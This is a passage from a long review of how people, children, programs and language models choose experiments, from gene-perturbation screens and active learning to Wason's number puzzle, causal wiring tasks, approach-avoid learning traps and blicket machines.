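The real data came from a screen of melanoma cells that targeted 248 genes, of which 221 passed quality checks. The number of cells per gene ranged from 3 to 435. Mean Difference again tended to score highest, but the methods produced very different networks. On 40 genes chosen for their good data, the two most similar networks, both from versions of DCDI, shared 28% of their arrows. On all 221 genes, no two networks shared more than 4.8%, so at most one of them can be close to the true network, and the data give no reliable way to tell which.

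### A learner that picks its next treatments

All of these screens fixed their list of perturbations at the start. In *Active learning-guided mechanistic modeling reveals context-specific regulators of CXCL9 expression*, Wang, Yelleswarapu and colleagues (2026) let a program choose which perturbations to try next. They wanted to find out what makes pancreatic cancer cells produce more CXCL9, a protein that attracts immune cells, which are scarce in most pancreatic tumours. They perturbed two cell lines, AsPC1 and BxPC3, with drugs and immune signalling proteins rather than guides.

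The study began with a fixed screen of 24 treatments in each cell line. Two signalling proteins, interferon gamma and TNF alpha, together raised CXCL9 by more than the sum of their separate effects. A drug that inhibits the protein IKK removed this extra increase only in AsPC1, and one that inhibits PI3K removed it only in BxPC3. A model learned from one line would therefore have made wrong predictions about the other. The evidence is thin because there were only two independent repeats. BxPC3 is also more sensitive to the signalling proteins, so AsPC1 received ten times the concentration, and part of the difference between the lines could be due to the dose.

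The program started from a network that Wang and colleagues had assembled from published research, with 94 unknown numbers for the strengths and speeds of its parts. It then worked in rounds:

1. Fit the network to the data ten times, which gives ten slightly different models.
2. Predict CXCL9 for every treatment not yet tested.
3. Choose four treatments, test them in the laboratory, and add the results to the data.

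They compared several ways of choosing treatments. One picks those with the highest predicted CXCL9, another picks those on which the ten models disagree most, and a third adds the two scores. In simulations of five rounds, choosing for high CXCL9 found 1.4 to 1.9 times as many effective treatments as random choice did. Choosing for disagreement gave better predictions across all treatments, with an R² of 0.93 compared with 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). Two rounds of laboratory experiments showed the same pattern for AsPC1. R² rose from 0.70 to 0.80 with selection for disagreement, but fell from 0.71 to 0.70 with selection for high CXCL9.

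In the second round, the combined score often led the program to choose inhibitors of AKT in AsPC1 and of p53 in BxPC3, and both treatments raised CXCL9. Neither protein belongs to the pathways best known for controlling CXCL9. But these choices alone don't show that AKT matters only in AsPC1 or p53 only in BxPC3. Showing that a regulator is specific to one line requires running the same test in both, as the first screen did with IKK and PI3K. If the program chooses tests separately for each line, the two resulting models may differ partly because they are based on different tests.

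Cell death also complicated this experiment. Some drug combinations produced less CXCL9 than predicted, and a marker of cell death was high in the same samples. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by adding the death marker to the CXCL9 reading and rescaling the total. After the correction, the treatments chosen for high CXCL9 ranked highest in the first round, as the simulations had suggested. But the correction raises the score of any treatment that kills many cells, so the ranking is weak evidence for the method.

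The program also depends on the network it starts with. When Wang and colleagues cut that network down to the two main pathways, the program could no longer find effective treatments that act through other pathways.

### Aiming for a cell state

Researchers who want to turn one kind of cell into another, for instance to grow replacement tissue, don't need to learn the whole gene network. In *Active learning for optimal intervention design in causal models*, Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) choose perturbations to find the one that brings a cell's average gene activity closest to a target.

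They assume that effects are linear and that the graph is known, so only the strengths of its arrows have to be learned. Let mᵢ be the target level of gene i, measured from its usual average, and let wᵢₖ be the strength of gene k's direct effect on gene i. The push that the experimenter has to give gene i is

aᵢ = mᵢ − Σₖ wᵢₖ · mₖ

The push makes up the difference between a gene's target level and what its regulators will already contribute. Suppose genes P and Q both regulate R, and the target is to raise P and Q by 1 and R by 3. If the two effects on R add up to 2, then R needs a push of 1. The push is the same whether the strengths are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, so the learner has no reason to find out which is right until a target raises P alone. Arrows out of genes that stay at their usual level don't affect the push, because the formula multiplies their strengths by zero.

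In simulations with 30 genes, this approach got closer to the target than several alternatives, including one designed to estimate every strength in the model. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on 36 genes from the melanoma screen, giving the learner data from ten cells at a time. The target was the state that cells reach when they lose the gene CDH19. The approach stayed closer to the target than choosing perturbations at random or always trying the current best guess. This test was fairly easy, because one of the 36 available perturbations was certain to produce the target state.

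A screen designed to recover the network would divide its cells among perturbations that test all the arrows, and might reveal errors in the graph. Zhang and colleagues' learner never checks the graph. For the melanoma test, they had inferred it from unperturbed cells, and such data usually can't determine the direction of every arrow. A wrong graph can still lead to a good perturbation for one target, but there is little reason to trust it for another.

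### Broad screens and targeted ones

The best argument for broad screens is that they find things nobody thought to look for. Replogle and colleagues noticed that blocking an obscure gene, C7orf26, had much the same effects as blocking the genes for three known parts of a large protein complex called Integrator. Further experiments confirmed that the gene's protein belongs to the complex. They also picked ten little-studied genes whose effects resembled those of genes involved in building ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, and found that nine of the ten were needed to build ribosomes. Comparisons like these become more useful with scale, because a screen of 10,000 genes costs roughly 100 times as much as a screen of 100 but allows about 10,000 times as many pairwise comparisons.

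The argument for targeted screens is that a broad screen's budget usually covers only a few cells per gene. In *PerturbPlan*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely three K562 screens were to detect a 25% change in a gene's activity. The chance was 79% for a screen of about 600 stretches of DNA that control genes, 62% for one of about 6,000, and 24% for Replogle and colleagues' screen of about 10,000 genes. Giving the three screens an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change would cost about $5,600, $29,000 and $1.7 million, respectively, at 2025 prices. The last screen would cost so much partly because it perturbs only one gene per cell, while the other two perturb several targets per cell. An analyst who overlooks the low chance of detection may record a missed effect as no effect, and a predictive model trained on those records will carry the same error.

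Experimenters can also save money by reading only selected genes in each cell. In data that Niu and colleagues examined, 53% of the sequencing went to the genes of interest with this method, compared with 4% when the laboratory read all genes. But the method works badly for some genes and misses any effect on genes outside the selection.

A laboratory that doesn't yet know which genes matter has good reason to start with a broad screen and then test the promising genes with more cells and in other cell lines. Replogle and colleagues partly followed this approach when they added genes with interesting effects in K562 to the list for RPE1. This saved work, but a gene that matters only in RPE1 had little chance of making the list.

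## Testing a favoured guess: number rules and wiring puzzles

A program can score every available experiment before it chooses one. People more often start with a guess and think of ways to test it, so the guess influences which tests they consider. Peter Wason studied this with a number puzzle in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). An experimenter tells a participant that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule. The participant proposes other sets of three numbers, writes down her reason for each, and learns whether each set fits. She announces the rule when she thinks she knows it, and can continue if she is wrong.

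The rule is only that the numbers increase. People tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. They try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and get a "yes" each time. Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 announced the correct rule on their first try and 21 found it eventually.

Wason used the participants' written reasons to count how many tests fitted their current guess and how many went against it. People who were right first time made 1.79 tests against their guess for every test that fitted it, while the others made 0.24. Among the others, the ratio was 0.50 for those who were right at the second attempt and 0.19 for those who were wrong again.

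The successful group has only six people, and the puzzle itself produces part of the difference. Someone who has guessed "even numbers that go up by two" can learn that this is too narrow only by trying a set that breaks it, or by announcing it and being told it is wrong. So anyone who began with a narrow guess and still got the first announcement right must have tried at least one set that broke their guess.

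### When a positive test can refute a guess

Many psychologists took people's behaviour on the puzzle as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of this behaviour is better described as a preference for positive tests. If the learner's current guess is right, a positive test should give a "yes" and a negative test should give a "no". Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess and the true rule overlap.

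| Current guess | True rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 1, 2, 3 gets a "yes" |
| Any increasing numbers | Even numbers rising by two | Yes: 1, 2, 3 gets a "no" | No |
| All even numbers | Any increasing numbers | Yes: 6, 4, 2 gets a "no" | Yes: 1, 2, 3 gets a "yes" |

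In Wason's puzzle, the guess is usually too narrow. Every set that fits it also fits the rule, so a person who makes only positive tests will always hear "yes". A negative test can refute her guess, but it may not. For example, if she tries 6, 4, 2, she hears "no", as her guess predicts.

If the guess and the rule are swapped, positive testing can expose the wrong guess. Someone who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" tries 1, 2, 3, expects a "yes" and gets a "no". Negative tests would have been useless to her, because any set that breaks her guess also breaks the rule.

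Positive tests are especially useful when few cases fit the rule. Suppose one set in 1,000 fits the guess, one in 1,000 fits the rule, and half of the sets that fit one also fit the other. A randomly chosen positive test then refutes the guess half the time, while a randomly chosen negative test does so about once in 2,000 tries. Similarly, an engineer looking for the cause of a rare fault does better to recreate the conditions she suspects than to try others at random.

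People don't always favour positive tests either. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them. They used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses.

### Wiring puzzles

For a causal question, positive testing often means looking at cases where the suspected cause is present. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* gives the example of someone who wonders whether a herb cures headaches and mostly observes people who take it. She may see many recoveries, but she can't tell how many of those people would have recovered without the herb.

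Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, worked out how to distinguish this habit from a search for information. They showed people a "computer chip" with three components, all switched off, and two wiring diagrams, one of which was correct. Clicking a component switched it on, along with any components it activated. Each wire worked 80% of the time, and no component came on by itself.

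Their model gives each component two scores. One is expected information gain, as defined earlier for experiments on graphs. The other measures how much of a diagram the component could activate:

PTS(a) = the larger, over the two diagrams, of (wires downstream of a) / (all wires in the diagram)

Take the diagrams A → B → C and B ← A → C, and suppose that both are equally likely.

| Component switched on | Information gain (bits) | Positive-test score |
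|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Switching on A lights up the whole chip 64% of the time under either diagram, so that result gives no reason to prefer one. Switching on B produces less activity, but it can turn on C only if the chip is a chain.

The model then assigns each person a weight θ between 0 and 1, and values a component at θ × information gain + (1 − θ) × positive-test score. Someone with θ = 1 cares only about information, and someone with θ = 0 cares only about activating as much of a diagram as possible. Another parameter allows for random choices. In this example the two best components are about equally attractive at θ = 0.51, and participants did split between A and B.

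The first experiment had 105 participants and 27 pairs of diagrams. People could earn a bonus of up to $1 for identifying the right diagram, minus ten cents for every click, and they chose correctly 87% of the time. Only the mixture of the two strategies could explain their first clicks. Many participants had weights between the two extremes, so they did not divide neatly into two groups. Those who gave more weight to information were more accurate.

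Positive testing was only slightly less accurate than clicking for information in these puzzles. After one click, an ideal reasoner would have picked the right diagram 85% of the time with positive testing and 92% of the time when clicking for information. In the second experiment, Coenen and colleagues widened this gap for some of their 122 participants. One group began with 20 puzzles where an ideal reasoner would be right only 62% of the time with positive testing, compared with 91% with information-seeking. For the other group, the figures were 93% and 95%. Both groups then solved the same 20 puzzles from the first experiment, and the group that had begun with the harder puzzles relied more on information-seeking.

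The journal version, *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (2015), adds a third experiment, in which time pressure made people shift back towards positive testing. Together, these results suggest that positive testing is a shortcut people use when thinking takes too much time or effort, and drop when they notice that it works badly.

But some people may not notice, because they misread the results. Coenen and Gureckis (2015), in *Are Biases When Making Causal Interventions Related to Biases in Belief Updating?*, told 61 participants which component to switch on and then asked how likely each diagram was. When switching on A lit up the whole chip in a puzzle like the one above, many participants favoured the diagram B ← A → C, although the result fits the chain equally well.

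In a second experiment with 121 people, those who made more positive tests also judged the evidence less accurately in general, but the link between positive testing and this particular mistake was weaker. It is unclear whether misreading results leads people to choose poor tests, or whether some people are worse at both.

### Children and adolescents

Children also mix the two strategies. Meng, Bramley and Xu (2018), in *Children's Causal Interventions Combine Discrimination and Confirmation*, gave six puzzles of this kind to 39 children aged five to seven, who made one intervention per puzzle. A mixture of the two strategies described their choices better than either strategy alone or random clicking.

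Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Causal intervention strategies change across adolescence*, tested 90 people aged 7 to 25 on 40 chips, chosen so that the two strategies favoured different components. The weight participants gave to information rose with age through childhood and adolescence, then levelled off. It was higher in people whose confidence closely tracked the strength of their evidence, even after allowing for age. Participants of all ages moved towards information-seeking in the second half of the experiment, although nobody told them how they were doing.

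Younger children may still be able to plan an informative test. Nussenbaum and colleagues suggest that children may prefer to run several easy tests instead of one that takes careful thought, but the experiment allowed only one click per chip.

In some settings, children adapt their tests well to what they expect. *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making* reports that 7- to 13-year-olds were more likely to try several switches together when they expected only one to work, and one at a time when they expected many to work. For example, a light might have six switches and come on if any working switch is on. If only one works, flipping three together gives one bit of information, compared with 0.65 bits for flipping one. If five work, flipping any three always turns on the light and so gives no information, while flipping one still gives 0.65 bits. Changing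 one thing at a time, as teachers often recommend, is therefore a poor strategy for a child who expects only one switch to work.

### Language models and hidden rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, April 2026) adapted Wason's puzzle for language models. It used 80 games with varied rules, each starting from a set of numbers that fits at least four of the rules. For example, −77, 75, −47 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model states a guess, proposes a test and is told whether the test fits the rule. It gets no feedback on its guesses. A game counts as a success if any of the guesses is right, even if the model later abandons it, which is an easier standard than Wason's participants had to meet.

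The models, from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and three sizes of Qwen3. Each Qwen3 model was run with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before each answer), making eleven versions in all. With the ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking to 73% for Gemini. Every version made more tests that fitted its guess than tests that went against it.

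Thinking helped the Qwen3 models find the rule, but it did not make them test against their guesses more often:

| Model | Success, no thinking | Success, thinking | Tests against per fitting test, no thinking | Tests against per fitting test, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a set that is opposite in that respect. The other asks for two rules, one for "DAX" sets, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" sets, which don't. Average success rates were:

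| | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six versions with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five versions without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, is an average over the two prompts and covers only the model versions with thinking. Asking for two rules made the versions without thinking perform worse.

Training can replace the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had produced under the opposites prompt, and its success rate with ordinary instructions rose from 41% to 64%. The same training also made the 8B model better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before training. The 32B model's gains in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance.

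*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) replaces numbers with categories, partly because the 2-4-6 puzzle is probably in models' training data. In one game the examples are a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, and the hidden category is "animal". All three are vertebrates, so a player will tend to guess too narrow a category. The player has 20 turns and, unlike in Jhaveri and colleagues' version, learns whether each guess it submits is right.

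They tested 12 models on 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had the highest success rate at 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 68%. The best model without extended reasoning was DeepSeek-V3.1, at 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with extended reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano at 12%. About 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Neither paper covers models released since June 2026, so the success rates probably understate what the best models can now do.

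### Whether confirmatory testing causes failure

Both papers find that models which test against their guesses more often also succeed more often. In FalsifyBench, the correlation between success and the share of positive tests was −0.78 across the 12 models. General ability could explain some of this, since a stronger model may be better at both choosing tests and thinking of rules. Bertolazzi and colleagues partly addressed this with a regression on all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between models. The link remained strong, with the estimated odds of success about 60 times lower when all tests were positive than when none were.

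But a game's difficulty could cause both the positive tests and the failure, since a model that has run out of ideas may keep repeating positive tests. FalsifyBench is also designed to create situations where positive tests cannot refute the guess, so a player that never tests outside its guess can discover the error only by submitting the guess. The results are good evidence that positive testing hurts when a guess is too narrow, but they provide little evidence about other cases.

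The guesses themselves matter too. Of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, 92% included at least one guess about the words instead of their meaning, such as "all items start with the letter a". Its guesses also partly overlapped with the true category 27 percentage points more often in the games it lost than in those it won. Negative tests could have refuted such guesses, but the model would still have had to think of a better one.

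Jhaveri and colleagues' results are less uniform within each model than across models. Under the ordinary prompt, ten of their eleven versions made tests in both solved and unsolved games, and in four of those ten the ratio of tests against the guess to tests that fitted it was lower in the solved games. Some of the hidden rules are also narrow, such as "all cube numbers". For those rules, a test that fits the guess can be the right one to make, but it still counts as a sign of bias in the ratio.

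The prompts provide stronger evidence because they are interventions. The same model plays the same games with and without the prompt, so differences in model ability or game difficulty can't explain the average improvement. But the prompts change more than the choice of tests. The opposites prompt also includes instructions for interpreting the answers, and the request for two rules makes the model describe what the hidden rule excludes. Qwen3-8B also wrote about twice as much per turn when asked for two rules.

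Some of the gains clearly came from something other than more testing against the guess. On rules about positive and negative numbers, asking Gemini for two rules raised its success from 40% to 93%, while its ratio of tests against the guess hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. On rules about number properties, such as primes and multiples, the same prompt raised QwQ-32B's ratio from 0.93 to 1.53, but its success fell from 76% to 52%. These comparisons involve only 15 and 25 games, respectively.

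When Jhaveri and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them all were equally likely, the opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but success stayed at 79% for one and rose only from 77% to 79% for the other. The researchers think this version was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much. Another possibility is that the prompt usually helps by getting models to generate more rules, which is unnecessary when they already have a list.

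The training results suggest that testing against the guess helps, though less than the headline comparison implies. Training on the 32B model's ordinary tests raised Qwen3-8B's success from 21% to 44%, with no clear change in its ratio. Training on the 32B model's tests under the opposites prompt raised success to 59% and the ratio from 0.15 to 0.38. The training examples also included the larger model's reasoning, which may account for some of the gain. A more direct experiment would let the model form its own guesses and have a program decide at random, in each round, whether the next test should fit the current guess or go against it.

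## Choices that end the sampling: approach-or-avoid tasks

In the number and wiring puzzles, a poor test only wasted a turn. Many tests outside the laboratory have other consequences. Someone who tries a new restaurant learns about the food but risks a bad meal. If the meal is bad, she probably won't go back, so what she learns later depends on how her first visits went.

Suppose an option wins half the time. A learner tries it once, stops if she loses, and tries once more if she wins. She then estimates the win rate as the share of her tries that won. Out of 100 such learners, we would expect:

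| Results | Learners | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 50 | 0 |
| Win, then loss | 25 | 0.5 |
| Win, then win | 25 | 1 |

The average estimate is 0.375, below the true value of 0.5. After one try the average was still right, with half the learners at 0 and half at 1. The second try then lowered the average among those who had won to 0.75, but those who had lost made no second try that could have raised theirs. The outcomes themselves are a fair sample. The 100 learners won 75 of their 150 tries, so pooling their records would give exactly 0.5.

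A learner who applies Bayes' rule to everything she recorded is not misled by the stopping rule. Her decision to go on depended only on results she already had, so it tells her nothing further about the win rate, and it drops out of the calculation. If she starts by treating all win rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a single loss leaves her with an estimate of 1/3. That is the right figure, because among all the options that would give her a loss on the first try, the average win rate really is 1/3. (This fails if something she didn't record affected both her choice and the outcome, as drink and lights did in the casino.)

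But she can't learn from tries she never makes. After that one loss, she knows the win rate could easily be anything from 3% to 78%. If another option reliably wins 40% of the time and she always picks the higher estimate, she will never try this one again, so her estimate will stay at 1/3. If she had overestimated it, she would have kept trying it and corrected her estimate. The mistakes that last are therefore mostly underestimates. Denrell and March named this pattern the hot stove effect in 2001.

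### A trap without bad luck

In that example, the learner was unlucky. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, show that people can keep a false belief even when chance plays no part in the outcomes. They call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a learning trap.

Their participants played beekeepers who met one cartoon bee at a time and chose whether to approach it. A friendly bee gave honey worth 1 point, a dangerous one cost 3 points, and avoiding a bee changed nothing and revealed nothing. The bees differed in four features, of which two mattered. For one participant, the dangerous bees might be those with both spots and antennae:

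| Bee | Points if approached | Two-feature rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, no antennae | +1 | Approach | Approach |
| Stripes, antennae | +1 | Approach | Approach |
| Spots, no antennae | +1 | Approach | Avoid |
| Spots, antennae | −3 | Avoid | Avoid |

The four kinds are equally common, so following the correct two-feature rule earns 12 points for every 16 bees. Someone who avoids all spotted bees earns 8. Every bee she approaches is friendly, as she expected. Her idea of which bees are safe is too narrow, so positive tests can't refute it, as in Wason's puzzle.

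In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), about 20% of participants learned the two-feature rule and about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. When participants also learned what would have happened with the bees they avoided, most of them found the two-feature rule.

### Selective attention

The proposed explanation, which Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, is that people look for the feature that best separates good from bad and stop attending to the others. For example, a learner's early stings may happen to draw her attention to spots. She begins to ignore antennae, so all spotted bees look alike to her. Because some of them sting, she avoids them all, and no longer has any experience that could direct her attention back to antennae.

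They tested this with ALCOVE, a computer model of how people learn categories, which can shift its attention towards features that help it predict. When the model received feedback only on bees it approached, it fell into the trap. When its attention was fixed equally on all features, it learned more slowly but came close to a perfect score. Another version could shift its attention and received feedback on as many bees as the trapped one, but on bees picked at random. It avoided the trap, which shows that the trapped model had enough data but its choices had left out bees it needed to learn about.

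People's early experience has a similar effect, as Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, found with 456 participants. They used bees with three features and controlled the order of the first 24. In the misleading order, one feature predicted danger perfectly for the first 18 bees, because one of the safe kinds had not yet appeared. In the helpful order, all the safe kinds appeared before the first dangerous bee. After 96 bees, participants faced a final 16 without feedback, and their choices showed which rule they were using. These are the results for four of the six groups:

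| Feedback | Early order | Two-feature rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every bee | Random | 72% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| Only on approached bees | Random | 48% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| Only on approached bees | Misleading | 40% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Only on approached bees | Helpful | 54% | 28.9% | 17.1% |

The misleading order doubled the share of trapped participants. When participants got feedback on every bee, only 8% of those given the misleading order were trapped. The helpful order reduced one-feature rules in a repeat of the experiment with abstract shapes, but not in the original or in another follow-up, so it did not reliably prevent the trap.

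Liu and colleagues then fitted a version of ALCOVE to each person's choices to estimate how unevenly they attended to the two relevant features. Attention was most uneven in the group that had the misleading order and feedback only on approached bees. *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2024) had already found that people whose attention narrowed early were more likely to end up trapped. These estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the same choices that reveal the rule. If someone sorts bees by spots alone, the model will estimate that they attend to spots. The experiment manipulated the order of the bees, so early experience clearly matters, but it is less clear that it works by narrowing attention.

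Eye movements are a more direct measure. In a 2023 study by Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky, children looked at more of the features than adults did and were less likely to be trapped. But children and adults also differ in other ways that could affect what they learn.

People can hold on to false beliefs even when they get full feedback. Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”*, cites an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which participants knew that a disease was rare and that a test for it was accurate. In each round they saw a test result, predicted whether the patient was ill, and then found out. They kept neglecting the rarity of the disease for up to 200 rounds. People who received no statistics at the start formed more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they paid more attention to the feedback.

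### Ways out

Rich and Gureckis tried three remedies in their 2018 experiments: making the outcomes less predictable, randomly hiding some features, and giving each bee its own markings. None helped people find the two-feature rule. Where fewer people used a one-feature rule, fewer also used the correct two-feature rule.

Changing the payoffs worked better. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed them, so that approaching three of the four kinds of bee lost participants 1 point and approaching the fourth gained them 3. When participants got feedback only on the bees they approached, 52% of those with the reversed payoffs learned the two-feature rule. Their odds of using it instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs. In a second experiment only 27% learned it, but the reversed payoffs still had an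 advantage over the original ones. Telling people in advance how many bees were dangerous made no difference by the final test.

Li and colleagues think that frequent losses make people pay more attention, but a simpler possibility is that the reversed payoffs let people see their mistakes. A one-feature rule leads people to avoid good bees under the original payoffs, so they never see the mistake, whereas the same kind of rule leads them to approach bad bees under the reversed payoffs. Someone who approaches every spotted bee when only those with antennae are good will lose a point on half of them, so she can tell that something is wrong. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because it changed both the number of losses and the visibility of the mistake. If the simpler explanation is right, adding losses will help only if people who follow the wrong rule incur them.

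Trapped learners can also discover their mistake by watching another learner's choices. Budiono and colleagues paired trapped participants with a computer program that chose bees by the two-feature rule. Participants saw which bees their partner approached, but not what happened next. About a third of the 25 participants with a partner found the two-feature rule, compared with none of the 19 who continued alone. When participants also read a description of their partner's rule, 80% escaped.

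A partner with the other one-feature rule is also informative. If I avoid spotted bees and my partner avoids bees with antennae, he will approach the spotted bees without antennae that I have been missing. Yet fewer than 10% of trapped learners escaped after watching such a partner, and just over 30% escaped when they also read his rule. More than 15% of those who read the rule adopted it, which moved them from one trap to another. A partner who avoids bees that I know are friendly may also look incompetent, which would give me a reason to ignore him.

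Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, got better results from partners like these. Their participants stopped playing and watched 32 of another player's choices in a row, again without outcomes. Nearly 40% of trapped learners found the two-feature rule after watching someone use it, and about 30% did after watching someone use the other one-feature rule. In the first experiment, 93% of those who watched someone use their own rule stayed trapped. Participants who already knew the right rule generally kept it whatever they watched, so people were not just copying. Hayes and colleagues suspect that an unbroken run of choices makes the other player's rule easier to work out. That fits with the conclusion Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) draw from five experiments in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, that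 working out the partner's rule is the main obstacle.

### Why children escape more often

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) adapted the bee game for young children. Some blocks, called zaffs, made a machine show a happy face and earned the child a sticker, while the others lost the child two stickers. Three of the four kinds of block were zaffs. Adults played an online version for stars worth two cents each. In the first study, 10% of the adults learned the two-feature rule and 69% learned a one-feature rule.

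Children might do better because they make different guesses or because they are more willing to test them. To find out, Liquin and Gopnik asked 64 children and 45 adults to guess whether each of the first four blocks was a zaff. Children's guesses did not clearly differ from adults', but what they did next differed greatly. The estimated chance of trying a block that they expected to bring a loss was 76% for four- and five-year-olds, 28% for six- and seven-year-olds and 6% for adults. Children were also more likely than adults to learn the right rule, and the number of blocks people had tried accounted for this difference.

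A further study assigned the evidence instead of letting people choose it. Half of the participants saw all four kinds of block on the machine, as a young child typically would, and half saw only three, as a typical adult would. Among those who saw all four, 59% of four- and five-year-olds and 43% of adults gave the two-feature rule, compared with 16% and 6% among those who saw three. This is good evidence that adults miss the rule mainly because of what they choose to look at.

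It is less certain that the children were seeking information. Later in the same study, the experimenter told everyone the rule and demonstrated it. When participants then chose for themselves, adults avoided 93% of the blocks that would bring a loss, but children avoided only 43%. Trying a block whose result you already know teaches you nothing, so some of the children may have liked putting blocks on the machine.

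### When avoidance pays

A learner who avoids spotted bees may be acting sensibly. Let q be her probability that spotted bees without antennae are friendly, and let N be the number of them she has still to meet. Approaching one costs 3 points if she is wrong. If they are friendly, she gains a point from this bee and from each later one. Testing is worthwhile on average if

q × N > 3 × (1 − q), or q > 3/(N + 3)

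With one such bee left, she should try it only if she is more than 75% sure that it is friendly. With 24 left, as at the start of Liu and colleagues' experiment, an 11% chance is enough. Avoidance therefore makes sense when few encounters remain or when the possible loss is very large, as it would be for someone who ate unfamiliar mushrooms to learn which ones are poisonous.

The children's game had only four blocks of each kind and a loss of two stickers, so the threshold began at 33% and rose. In the study that asked for guesses, adults finished with an average of 11.2 stars, while four- and five-year-olds had 8.8 stickers despite being better at learning the rule. This gives some support to the adults' caution, although the children also lost stickers on blocks where they had good reason to expect a loss.

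The defence is much weaker in longer tasks. Among Liu and colleagues' participants who got feedback only on the bees they approached, those who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with 98 points, compared with 123 for those who mostly used the two-feature rule. Approaching the right kind of bee once could have lost the first group at most 3 points, and would in fact have earned them one. They still did better than people who followed neither rule, who finished with 85, so a simple rule that avoids losses is a reasonable place to start, but people who never check it can miss out on many points. The world may also change after someone has stopped looking, and *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) links being trapped to missing such changes.

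Even when avoidance is the best choice, it doesn't justify believing that the avoided options are bad. A careful learner would record them as untested, as would a careful AI agent that leaves a region unmeasured when it plans its own experiments. In the 2015 bee experiment, 25% of hives were dangerous. People who got feedback only on the bees they approached estimated 36% on average, compared with 28% for people who got feedback on all bees, though this difference could be due to chance.

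A wrong belief may also harm someone other than the one who holds it. Rich and Gureckis give the example of a firm that screens job applicants by a few features and turns away many good ones. The firm may be satisfied with the people it hires, and never finds out how the others would have done. It could learn more by occasionally hiring someone its rule would reject, but the rejected applicants have much more to gain from that test than the firm.

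## The blicket machine: children, adults and language models

Learners in the bee game missed a rule because finding it meant risking a loss. People can also miss a rule when testing carries no risk, if they never try the combination that would reveal it. Psychologists study this with a toy machine that Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look no different from the other objects, so the learner tries objects alone or together to work out which are blickets and what rule the machine follows. One blicket is enough under an "any" rule, while an "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine at once. Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the light, so the learner has to find the equation as well as the arrows.

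### Counting the hypotheses

Four objects can form 16 different sets of blickets, including the empty set. With two possible rules, that makes 32 hypotheses. Suppose the blickets are A and B, and the learner tries each object on its own:

| Object tested | "Any" rule: light | "Any" rule: hypotheses left | "All" rule: light | "All" rule: hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | 9 | Off | 23 |
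| B | On | 4 | Off | 18 |
| C | Off | 2 | Off | 15 |
| D | Off | 1 | Off | 13 |

If A lights the machine, nine hypotheses remain: the eight "any" rules whose blickets include A, and the "all" rule with A as the only blicket. If it doesn't, the other 23 remain. Testing each of the four objects alone is enough to settle the "any" case. In the "all" case, these tests leave 13 hypotheses, and repeating them rules out no more. A learner who stops there has a selective model, in which she knows that no single object lights the machine but can't tell whether it needs two objects or is broken.

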